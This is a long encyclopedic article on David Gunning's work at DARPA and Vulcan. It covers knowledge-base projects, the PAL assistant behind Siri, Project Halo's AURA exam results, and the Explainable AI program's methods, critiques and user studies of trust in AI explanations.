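# David Gunning and DARPA's Explainable AI and Machine Common Sense programs

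## Gunning's career and the work of a DARPA program manager

David Gunning is an American research manager who has directed artificial intelligence projects for the US government on and off since the 1990s. He did most of that work during three terms at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. In his third term he created Explainable AI, a program to build systems that can explain their outputs to users, and launched Machine Common Sense, which aimed to give machines the everyday knowledge that people seldom state. He holds a master's degree in computer science from Stanford University and another in experimental and cognitive psychology from the University of Dayton, according to *David Gunning*, his staff biography at ARPA-H, the federal health research agency he joined in 2025.

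Gunning was a program manager at DARPA. The agency has no laboratories of its own, so a program manager conceives a research program, chooses its central question, selects outside teams to work on it, sets the test for success and directs the teams' funding for a limited term. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, mention stealth aircraft, smart weapons and autonomous vehicles among the advances credited to the agency. Contractors built all of these. In the work described below, Gunning was likewise responsible for the choice of problem and test, and the teams were responsible for what they made.

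His career spans two very different ways of building AI. In the older one, people write facts and rules in a formal language to create a knowledge base, which a program can use to reason. For example, given the rules "every eukaryotic cell has a nucleus" and "a yeast cell is a eukaryotic cell", the program can conclude that a yeast cell has a nucleus and print those two rules as its grounds. These systems were very expensive to build, and they tended to fail as soon as they encountered a situation that didn't match what people had written.

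The newer way is deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks that form their own internal representations of data instead of following rules written by people. A network that learns to recognize cells in microscope images starts with arbitrary numerical settings, often millions of them, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs match the labels on the training examples. An engineer can print every one of those numbers and still not know why the network labeled a given image "yeast", because a single number doesn't necessarily represent "nucleus" or "wall". Such a network is called a "black box" because people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other.

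### The first two DARPA terms

Gunning held a leadership role at the Air Force's research laboratory as well as his DARPA posts. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020), a history by three veterans of the agency, dates his first DARPA term from 1994 to 2000. One program he managed then, High Performance Knowledge Bases, aimed to show that teams could build knowledge bases of more than 100,000 logical statements quickly enough to be useful. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998), which Gunning co-wrote, describes more than 15 contractors and two shared "challenge problems", one in crisis management and one in reasoning about a battlefield. The teams faced such problems at the end of each program year, and the main program of Gunning's second term, in the 2000s, also had a yearly test.

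Command Post of the Future, which began in the late 1990s, had the more visible outcome. The original plan called for an integrated planning environment for commanders and their staffs, with a managed knowledge base, automated planning and reasoning, speech and gesture control, and displays tailored to each user. Military users and engineers then developed it together through short rounds of prototyping and trial, a method the program called a double helix. Most of the AI was dropped in the process. According to Brachman, Gunning and Burke, this included the heavy knowledge-based components and the speech and gesture control. The resulting system was a shared visual workspace where an officer could pull data from dozens of previously separate sources into one view and drag in items from a colleague's view. The US Army adopted it as its command-and-control system for Iraq and Afghanistan,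 according to DARPA's *The AI intermediary* (2018), a summary of a podcast interview with Gunning.

In his second term, from 2003 to 2008, Gunning worked on a more ambitious program, Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), and made the public case for it in a speech at DARPATech, an agency conference. Gunning (2004) argued in *Beyond Science Fiction* that the computer assistants of the day failed because they were brittle, meaning they could neither reason nor learn. His example was a visitor driving to DARPA's office in Virginia for the first time. The visitor works out a route from general knowledge of maps and traffic, then learns about rush hour and short cuts over repeated trips. A satellite navigation unit gives a better route on the first day but repeats it every day after, and it can't help if the visitor decides to take the train. Psychologists call this kind of human learning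 cognitive skill acquisition, and Gunning made it the program's target. A system should reason its way through a new task, slowly if need be, and then get better with each repetition.

He also gave a military example, in which a commander asks an assistant for a warning if there is enemy activity on the left flank. The assistant needs to know what a flank is and infer where the left one now lies. It may have to ask whether "activity" means any vehicle or only coordinated movement by a whole unit, and it needs enough perception to avoid asking while the commander is talking. It should also do all of this better next time. Gunning argued that separate research fields had spent twenty years on each of these abilities and nobody had put them together.

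DARPA gave contracts to two teams. SRI International, a research institute in California, brought in researchers from across the country, while Carnegie Mellon University used researchers from its own campus. Each team was to produce a working prototype every year for five years and take a yearly "go/no-go" test. The test measured how much the whole system's performance improved after a week of learning, so skills programmed in beforehand did not help a team pass. Brachman, Gunning and Burke admit that the exercise was often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive, but say the strain led to some new insights.

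Siri, Apple's voice assistant, traces back to SRI's half of the PAL program. Adam Cheyer, SRI's chief architect on the project, used the team's assistant every day and built a lighter version, along with a simple framework for joining components, called Active Ontologies. As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI put its own money into an assistant for the new iPhone and spun out a company, Siri, Inc., with Active Ontologies as its technical foundation. Apple then bought the company. In a sidebar to the same history, Cheyer counts more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities on the SRI project and says that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA's support. Neither Cheyer nor Gunning is a neutral source on that claim. Their account also qualifies the usual claim that PAL "produced" Siri, because Siri used the framework but much of what the DARPA assistant could do never reached the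 commercial product.

Gunning ended the 2004 speech with five problems that PAL did not fully cover, and asked the audience for ideas. The first was core knowledge: what a learning system must know before it can learn anything else, and how it could acquire so much. He returned to that question in his third term, with Machine Common Sense. The other four were reasoning by analogy, recognizing new situations, communicating through sketches and pictures, and alternative overall designs; the list did not include explaining a conclusion to the user.

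### Project Halo and the price of writing knowledge down

Between his terms at DARPA, Gunning held senior posts at Cycorp, which built the very large hand-written knowledge base Cyc, at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and at Vulcan Inc., the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. He also co-founded SET Corporation. The Vulcan work is the best documented of these, and it shows in detail what a knowledge base can do and what it costs.

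Vulcan's Project Halo pursued a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and answer new questions about it. The project tested its systems on the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. In a six-month pilot in 2002, teams from SRI, Cycorp and a company called Ontoprise each encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) reports that their knowledge bases answered between 30 and 50 percent of the exam questions correctly. Specialists in knowledge representation wrote every rule, at roughly $10,000 a page, and translated each question into logic by hand. The chemistry professors who graded the pilot scored the justifications lower than the answers. Some justifications from Cycorp's system ran to more than 16 pages, and a program can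 print every step of its reasoning without explaining its answer to a chemist.

All of that happened before Gunning joined Vulcan, as did the start of the second phase in 2004 and a first test of its prototype in 2006. He was at DARPA until 2008, so the basic design of the second-phase system was not his. The final evaluation took place in 2008 and 2009, around the time he arrived. By the fall of 2010 he was a senior research program manager at Vulcan, in charge of that system and of plans for HaloBook, an electronic textbook that could answer its reader's questions.

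SRI, the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing had built the system, called AURA, to work without the specialists. A scientist with a graduate degree would get about 20 hours of training and then enter knowledge directly. A different person, with as little as a high-school education in the subject, would get four hours of training and then ask questions.

For example, to encode the fact that all cells have a plasma membrane, chromosomes that carry genes, and ribosomes, the scientist highlights the passage in an on-screen biology textbook and underlines the important words. AURA searches its knowledge base for matching concepts and finds a bare concept called Cell. The scientist creates the missing concepts, such as Ribosome, and connects them to Cell in a diagram, choosing each link from a fixed menu of relations such as "has-part" and "is-inside". AURA then turns the diagram into a logical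 rule that every cell has a ribosome and a chromosome as parts, and that the other relations in the diagram also hold.

Next comes the eukaryotic cell, the kind with a true nucleus. The scientist enters it as a subclass of Cell, so it inherits the ribosomes and chromosomes, and adds a nucleus. So far the diagram says only what a eukaryotic cell must have. To let the program recognize one, the scientist also marks the nucleus as a sufficient condition, and AURA writes a second rule:

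Something is a eukaryotic cell if and only if it is a cell that has a nucleus as one of its parts.

One exam question describes a cell seen under an electron microscope, with a cell wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole, and asks whether it is eukaryotic, plant, prokaryotic or bacterial. The questioner leaves out the microscope, restates the facts in simplified English and asks a separate yes-or-no question for each choice. For the first, AURA creates an imaginary cell with those three parts, drops the word "central" because the knowledge base doesn't use it, and checks the cell against its rules. The cell has a nucleus, so the answer is yes. Plant cells are eukaryotic, so the questions for "eukaryotic" and "plant" should both be answered yes, and the questioner must choose the better answer.

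Scientists leave out details when they write, and AURA's reasoning engine could guess some of them. The chemists' diagram for water contains a hydrogen ion and a hydroxide ion. If a user says that two water molecules in a diagram are the same molecule, the engine also treats their hydrogen ions as the same, although nobody wrote a rule that each molecule has only one. This guess doesn't follow logically, but Gunning and colleagues found that such guesses were seldom wrong and spared authors a lot of tedious detail.

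When AURA worked, its output was easy to check. Asked how far a car travels while it accelerates from 12 to 25 meters per second in 6.0 seconds, it answered 111 meters. It listed the given values, calculated the acceleration from *a* = (*v* − *u*)/*t* as 2.2 meters per second squared, and substituted that into *s* = *ut* + ½*at*². A physics teacher could look for mistakes in that working line by line, but a neural network does not produce anything comparable by default.

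Vulcan hired an outside firm, BBN Technologies, for the final evaluation. AP teachers wrote new questions, and other AP teachers graded the answers. The table gives the results for knowledge bases written by experienced authors, one scientist per subject, who had each worked alongside AURA's developers for many months.

| Subject | Textbook pages encoded | Share of the full AP syllabus | Correct on all new questions |
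|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 23% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 67 | 11% | 18% |
| Physics | 78 | 15% | 36% |

The physics figure comes from the chart in *Project Halo Update*, but the article's text puts it above 40 percent. On questions the authors had while writing the knowledge bases, all three knowledge bases scored between 70 and 80 percent. I think the gap between the two results is the main finding of any test like this one, and here it shows that much of the apparent competence was preparation for particular questions.

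Performance fell most in chemistry because the person who wrote the chemistry rules had tuned them too closely to the known questions, and because AURA gave users no way to enter step-by-step procedures such as balancing a reaction.

Even these scores slightly overstate the system's ability, because the people who put the questions to AURA already knew the right answers and could tell when a rewording had worked. Users also had to describe any diagram in words and supply the common-sense knowledge that a question left unstated.

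The biology results show most clearly how much time the work took. The experienced author spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or nearly 14 hours a page, and scored 76 percent on a set of 50 new questions chosen to suit AURA's abilities. A newly trained biologist scored 21 percent on the same set after 120 hours and 60 percent after another 180. An experienced author also reached 60 percent, but in 120 hours. So scientists could learn the work, as Vulcan had hoped, but they needed weeks of practice on top of the 20-hour course. A team of three biologists in India scored 75 percent on all the new biology questions, compared with the SRI author's 47 percent. The team spent about as much total time as three biologists working separately had spent in the main experiment. This was the project's most encouraging result, but it covered less than a quarter of one introductory course.

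Entering knowledge into AURA took hours per page, and each new concept depended on others that someone had to enter first. Only trained knowledge engineers could add a new relation to the menu. No knowledge base built by a single author scored above 80 percent, even on questions known in advance. Gunning and his colleagues attributed this limit to kinds of knowledge that AURA could not yet represent or reason with, including everyday common sense.

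### Return to DARPA, and after

Gunning rejoined DARPA in December 2015, on assignment from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, according to an archived DARPA staff page. By then, research money and talent had moved to deep learning, after a deep network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep learning avoided the expense of writing rules by hand, which had taken 14 hours a page on Halo, but it left no rules for a physics teacher to check. Explainable AI, the first program of Gunning's third term, addressed this problem.

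Gunning handed Explainable AI to another program manager, Matt Turek, in 2019 and left for Facebook, now Meta, as a technical program manager in its AI research group. By 2021 he had retired. He came out of retirement in January 2025 to join ARPA-H, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, as a program manager in its Proactive Health office. Program managers there create and lead the agency's programs, much as they do at DARPA. ARPA-H's *Programs* listed 28 programs in January 2026, none of them under Gunning.

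## How the Explainable AI program was designed

DARPA published the broad agency announcement for Explainable AI, the document that set out the program's goals and invited proposals, on August 10, 2016. Gunning briefed prospective bidders the next day. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides for that briefing, listed six questions that a user should be able to put to a system. Another slide shows a system that searches video for an intelligence analyst and labels one clip "two trucks performing a loading activity". For that clip, the questions come to something like this:

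- "Why did you do that?" Which parts of the clip led to the label?
- "Why not something else?" What ruled out two trucks parked side by side?
- "When do you succeed?" On what kinds of footage is this label usually right?
- "When do you fail?" Does the system make more mistakes at night, or with smaller vehicles?
- "When can I trust you?" Is this clip one of the reliable kind?
- "How do I correct an error?" If the trucks were only parked, what can the analyst do about the next such clip?

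An explanation of one output can show why the system chose one label over another. The questions about success, failure and trust concern its behavior over many clips, so the analyst also needs a mental model, an understanding of how the system works and what it will do next. Gunning treated error correction as optional, putting "perhaps" beside it on one slide and listing it as "extra credit" on another.

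In their 2019 article *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha condensed these aims into a definition of explainable AI as AI that can give a user its rationale, its strengths and weaknesses, and a sense of how it will behave in the future.

### The intended users

Early in the program, Gunning met with US government analysts. One told him that algorithms kept recommending items for her to investigate, but she had to put her own name on any recommendation she passed on and would take the blame if it was a mistake. Gunning told this story in a January 2019 interview with TechTalks, *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*.

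His other intended user was the operator of an autonomous vehicle. In *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an interview for the military communications association AFCEA, he described an operator who sends an unmanned vehicle on a long mission and wants to debrief it when it returns. If it turned around halfway, the operator needs to know why before deciding what to delegate to it next time. Gunning told TechTalks that vehicles trained by deep learning were not quite in the field yet, so here DARPA was preparing for a problem it expected.

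Neither user is a machine learning expert. This was deliberate, because other groups were already building tools to help developers inspect their own networks, and Gunning was glad to leave that work to them.

The choice of user is also the reason for the program's name. Gunning and Aha preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because the program aimed to give people effective explanations and drew on the psychology of explanation. They thought a summary of a system's inner workings was not a sufficient explanation, a problem already seen in Project Halo's 16-page justifications.

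The military purpose was controversial by the time of these interviews. Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Defense Department project that used AI to detect objects in images and video, and some had resigned. Gunning spoke in Dublin in December 2018, and Silicon Republic's *I've worked enough with the US military* (2019) reported his response. He said he understood the protesters' view but disagreed, because in his experience the US military were "the good guys" and needed help. He did not want an arms race over "the most vicious AI system around" but was unsure how to avoid one, since the United States would not want to fall behind once its enemies used the technology.

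Gunning told Silicon Republic that under Defense Department policy a human would make the final decision on using lethal weapons. He described the policy to TechTalks as constant "human supervision", which is a looser condition because a supervisor may only be able to intervene, rather than make the decision. He added that DARPA did not get involved in that policy question. He based his argument for explanation on non-lethal tasks, saying that a system will be more useful and more ethical if soldiers better understand when to trust it. That argument doesn't address the Maven protesters' objection to helping with the work at all.

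### Schedule, teams and handover

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), dates the program's formulation to 2015. DARPA announced the program in August 2016, and research began in May 2017. In 2019 Gunning handed it to Matt Turek, a computer vision researcher who had joined DARPA in 2018. The program ended in 2021.

Gunning had told bidders to expect eight to twelve developer teams, each with $800,000 to $2 million a year, and DARPA chose eleven. Each team needed a machine learning group and a human-computer interaction group, because it had to deliver both an explainable model and an interface that turned the model's contents into explanations. The table is based on Gunning's 2017 program update in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and the later descriptions by Gunning and Aha.

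| Lead organization | Problem area | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Train a second network to explain the first; build networks from labeled modules |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiment on a trained model and build a causal model of its behavior |
| UCLA | Both | Combine neural networks with graphs of parts, causes and goals |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Write programs by hand and let a network learn only the choices left open |
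| PARC | Autonomy | Put a model of human reasoning between a drone's network and its operator |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Make systems that learn by trial and error explain their actions |
| SRI International | Data analysis | Show the parts of an image that support an answer |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Label individual neurons with concepts |
| UT Dallas | Data analysis | Use probabilistic logic in place of deep learning |
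| Texas A&M | Data analysis | Train a simple model to mimic a deep one |
| Rutgers | Data analysis | Choose the training examples that best convey what a model has learned |

"Data analysis" meant finding items of interest in collections of video, images and text, and "autonomy" meant learning to control a simulated vehicle or agent through a series of decisions. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, surveyed the psychology of explanation and advised the developers. The Naval Research Laboratory carried out the evaluation.

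Phase 1 lasted 18 months, and each team tested its system on a problem of its own choosing. Phase 2 lasted 30 months. The laboratory was originally going to set common problems so that DARPA could compare the teams directly, but the program's leaders gave up that comparison because they decided they would learn more from a wide range of problems. Gunning designed the program and ran phase 1, including the first evaluation in the fall of 2018, and Turek ran most of phase 2.

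### Deep explanation: matching neurons to concepts

Gunning planned for three technical strategies. One of them, deep explanation, keeps the neural network but changes or adds to it so that people can read some of what it has learned. Gunning's 2017 update included an example, Network Dissection, which researchers at MIT developed. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) examines whether single neurons in an image network respond to things that people have words for.

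They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to lamps and bedrooms, and most of the labels marked the exact pixels that a concept covered. They ran every image through a trained network and recorded where each neuron responded most strongly, keeping the top 0.5 percent of positions. Then they compared those regions with the pixels labeled for each concept:

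score = (area that the neuron's region and the concept share) ÷ (area that either of them covers)

Suppose a neuron's strongest responses cover 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 3,000, and they share 400. Together they cover 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.11. The researchers counted any neuron scoring above 0.04 as a detector for its best-scoring concept, so this one would be a lamp detector. A system can use such labels to produce explanations like Gunning and Aha's example from the Raytheon BBN team, that an object is a bicycle "because it has two wheels and handlebars".

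The threshold is low, and the labels are imperfect. Human raters approved the automatic labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, 71 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for descriptions written by people. The method also can't identify concepts missing from the labeled images.

### Interpretable models: Bayesian rule lists

The second strategy replaces the opaque model with one that people can read. Gunning and Aha cite Bayesian rule lists as an early example, which Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, published before the program began. One of their lists predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic:

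1. If the passenger was male and adult, the chance of survival was 21 percent.
2. Otherwise, if in third class, 44 percent.
3. Otherwise, if in first class, 96 percent.
4. Otherwise, 88 percent.

A girl in third class fails the list's first condition and meets the second, so her predicted chance is 44 percent. The list that produces this prediction also explains it.

A computer learns the list from data. It first collects every condition that applies to enough cases, such as "male and adult". Then it repeatedly adds, removes or moves a condition and checks how well the new list fits. The method is set in advance to prefer short lists with short conditions, so it chooses a longer list only if that list fits the data better. The percentage beside each rule is close to the share of survivors among the people in the data who reach that rule.

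Letham and colleagues also tested the method on 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, 14 percent of whom had a stroke within a year. The computer chose from more than 4,000 drugs and medical conditions and produced lists of seven rules. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The rule lists scored 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂, a score that doctors already used, and 0.704 for a standard decision tree. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees and are hard to read, scored 0.774.

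### Model induction: LIME

Model induction explains a black-box model without changing it. A separate program varies the model's inputs, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to the results. Gunning and Aha's example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME explains one prediction at a time, because a simple model may match a complicated one near a single case even when it can't match it everywhere.

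For a photo *x* and a black box *f*, the explanation is the simple model *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

*G* is the family of simple models allowed, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Each *z* is a copy of the photo with some patches grayed out, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain. The weight πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance *D* from the original grows, and σ sets how quickly.

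In this example with invented numbers, a classifier gives a photo of a husky a 0.90 probability of being a wolf. The photo has two patches, the snow and the animal's face, and *g* is a weighted sum of the patches that remain. πₓ is 1 for the full photo and 0.5 for a copy with one gray patch. A copy with both patches gray adds the same error to every candidate *g*, so this example omits it. The best fit is *g* = 0.76 × snow + 0.16 × face.

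| Copy of the photo | *f*(*z*) | πₓ(*z*) | *g*(*z*′) | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and face visible | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| Only snow visible | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.0008 |
| Only face visible | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.0008 |

The errors add up to 0.002. Swapping the two weights, so that the face gets 0.76, raises the total to about 0.36. If Ω limits the explanation to one patch, snow alone gives an error of 0.02 and the face alone gives 0.48, so LIME would highlight the snow and a user would learn that this classifier detects snow.

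Ribeiro and colleagues ran a real test of this kind. They trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the classifier was bad, students were right to trust it less, so the test can't show whether explanations also help people keep trusting a good one. Gunning used a husky-and-wolf case in his AFCEA interview, but AFCEA's account doesn't mention a deliberate flaw.

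### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Gunning and Aha wrote of an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and illustrated it with a graph labeled "notional", meaning that it did not plot measurements. In the graph, deep learning ranks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees are the reverse. Gunning's 2017 update has one curve for "today" and a higher one for "tomorrow", so he saw the trade-off as a limitation of current methods that research could reduce.

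Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the trade-off a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; final version 2019), using DARPA's graph as her example. She also co-wrote the rule-list paper that Gunning and Aha cite. She objected that the graph was not based on data, that its axes had no units, and that it was unclear which algorithms should be compared to draw it, since comparing a decision tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair.

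Her claim is about data that come as a table of meaningful features, such as age or number of prior arrests. She argued that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on such data. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came when researchers could read a model, notice errors in the data and fix them, so interpretability improved accuracy.

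Rudin also objected to explaining black boxes at all. She argued that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a user can't tell where. Even an explanation that predicts the same outputs may use different features from the black box. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

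Other explanations contain too little detail to be useful. A heat map shows which parts of a photo influenced a network's output, but she showed nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same picture. Black boxes also make it hard for a judge to add outside information. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, over half of all forms will contain an error.

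Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules learned from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so this comparison is weaker evidence against deep learning than it looks. But she also cites separate studies in which standard machine learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at predicting re-arrest.

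Rudin also offered a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one on a given dataset. Many different models often fit limited data about equally well, so this set may be large, and a large, varied set probably includes a simple model. She presents this as likely, not certain, and admits that the simple model may be hard to find.

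She therefore proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organizations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify for deployment.

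Rudin is right about the graph, but her strongest evidence comes from a different kind of problem. DARPA's teams mostly worked with images, video and simulated vehicles, and she accepts that deep learning has "major performance gains" in computer vision. For images, she proposes a network that compares parts of a photo with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a blue jay, and adds up the similarities. She reports that it is about as accurate as an ordinary network but harder to train. Gunning would have counted that as deep explanation, so the two sides disagree most about model induction. Even there, Rudin grants that an imperfect explanation can expose a serious flaw. She describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, and says that either an interpretable model or an explained one would have revealed this.

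Research from the program also undermined the graph. The 2021 retrospective reports evidence that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance, because the explanations give it more information to learn from, though this may not hold in every case. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy and readability can vary separately. They mixed the signals of all the neurons in one layer of AlexNet, which cut the number of distinct concept detectors by 80 percent. When they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7 percent with this kind of mixing and 51.9 percent without it. Networks with more object detectors also tended to classify images better, the opposite of what the graph would suggest. However, the number of detectors is only a rough measure of what a user understands.

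Recent work on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares a large pretrained network with a modified version that shows how much each training example counted toward a prediction. Across 55 datasets, the original averaged 83.05 percent accuracy and the modified version 82.87 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the modified version still uses a neural network to determine which examples are similar, so Rudin might not accept it as interpretable.

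*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be fully interpretable and tests it on seven datasets. The network matched or beat an ordinary one on six. XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, beat the interpretable network on six, usually by a little but once by 0.942 to 0.878 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Simpler models did much worse on some of the datasets. Logistic regression, one of the methods Rudin expects to do about as well as complex ones, scored 0.358 on a dataset where XGBoost scored 0.974.

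Interpretable models can also take more computing time to train, as Rudin had conceded. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) evaluates sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those that search for the smallest possible model take significantly longer to train.

For tables of meaningful features, a well-chosen interpretable model is often only slightly less accurate than an opaque one. Letham and colleagues' stroke results fit this pattern, with a score of 0.756 for a readable rule list and 0.774 for random forests. Averaging over many rule lists raised the score to 0.775, but the result was no longer a list that a doctor could read. For images and video, a short list of rules about pixels can't seriously compete with a deep network, so an analyst who works with video will probably have to rely on explanations of a network, whether the network was built to provide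 them or another program infers them from outside.

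## What the Explainable AI program learned about explanation and trust

Engineers can measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its outputs with the correct labels, but they can't score explanations this way, because the same explanation may help one person and confuse another. Gunning and Aha concluded that only experiments with people could test explanations, so the program had its developer teams run user studies. The psychology team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition worked out what those studies should measure.

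### From an explanation to appropriate trust

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out the team's model of how an explanation should affect a user. Here are its steps for the analyst whose system labels a clip "two trucks performing a loading activity", with invented details:

1. The system gives an explanation, such as highlighting the crates between the trucks. Independent judges can rate its "goodness" with a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. The analyst can rate her own satisfaction, meaning how well she feels she understands the system.
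2. The explanation improves her mental model. She now expects the system to recognize loading when there are crates and to miss it when the cargo is loose gravel. Researchers can test this by asking her to predict the label on a new clip.
3. The better mental model improves her task performance, so she reports more of the right clips.
4. It also gives her appropriate trust. She accepts the label on clips with crates and checks the gravel clips herself.

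The program used five measures of an explanation's effectiveness: goodness, satisfaction, mental model, task performance and appropriate trust. Teams also checked whether making a system explainable had reduced its accuracy.

Satisfaction with an explanation is easy to measure with a questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues tested theirs on eight volunteers, who rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but, with so few people, not statistically significant by the usual standard. Even a perfect questionnaire would only measure whether the analyst feels she understands the system, and she could feel that way while misunderstanding it.

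The team presented the whole chain as a hypothesis. It wanted explanations to raise trust only where that trust is justified, as *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues. By that standard, LIME's husky test succeeded, because the students came to trust a bad classifier less.

An example with invented numbers shows how appropriate trust differs from high trust. A system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. For each question, the user either accepts the system's answer or chooses the opposite.

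| User | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 percent at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Has largely appropriate trust | 76 | 14 | 90 |

The user who always accepts follows the system into all 20 of its mistakes, which researchers call over-reliance. Accepting 80 percent of the answers might sound more sensible, since it matches the system's accuracy, but a user who does this at random throws away 16 correct answers to catch 4 wrong ones. The third user does better because she rejects mostly the wrong answers. In general:

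correct decisions = 80 + (wrong answers rejected) − (correct answers rejected)

An explanation therefore improves on accepting every answer only if it leads the user to reject more wrong answers than correct ones. This gets harder as systems improve, because they give fewer wrong answers.

To find out whether explanations had such an effect, the Naval Research Laboratory gave the teams a template with four experimental conditions:

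- No explanation: people use the explainable system with its explanations switched off.
- Full explanation: the system explains every decision.
- Partial explanation: the system leaves out some parts of its explanations.
- Baseline: people use a state-of-the-art system that can't explain itself.

Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of the explanations, and the partial condition helps show which parts matter. Comparing the baseline with the explainable system when it gives no explanations shows whether making the system explainable reduced its performance. A buyer would mostly care how the full system compares with the baseline.

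### What the user studies found

According to Turek's 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, about 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 did the experiments alone.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that didn't. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were most useful when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also hurt performance. Turek's slide cites a May 2019 evaluation report on phase 1, so some of these lessons probably date from Gunning's time, but the slide doesn't identify which ones.

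Turek also reported that systems that take advice gain significantly more trust than systems that only explain themselves, a finding that came from UC Berkeley after the 2019 handover. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving model that writes a short observation about the road, turns it into a command such as "slow down", and steers accordingly. If the model misses something, a person can supply the observation. In a simulator, the car failed to stop for red lights in heavy rain and for stop markings on the road. It failed less often after the researchers told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign".

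Twenty people then rated their trust in the car from 1 to 5. Ten saw only its driving (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020, supplemental material). The other ten saw the driving with heat maps and written explanations, and also saw the car before and after it received advice. Explanations raised trust slightly, and advice raised it much more.

Ten ratings per condition is very few. The people who saw the car take advice also saw it drive better afterward, so they may have trusted it more because it now stopped at red lights. That would be a good reason to trust it, but it wouldn't show that taking advice by itself builds trust. The study also measured how much people trusted the car but didn't test whether they knew when to trust it.

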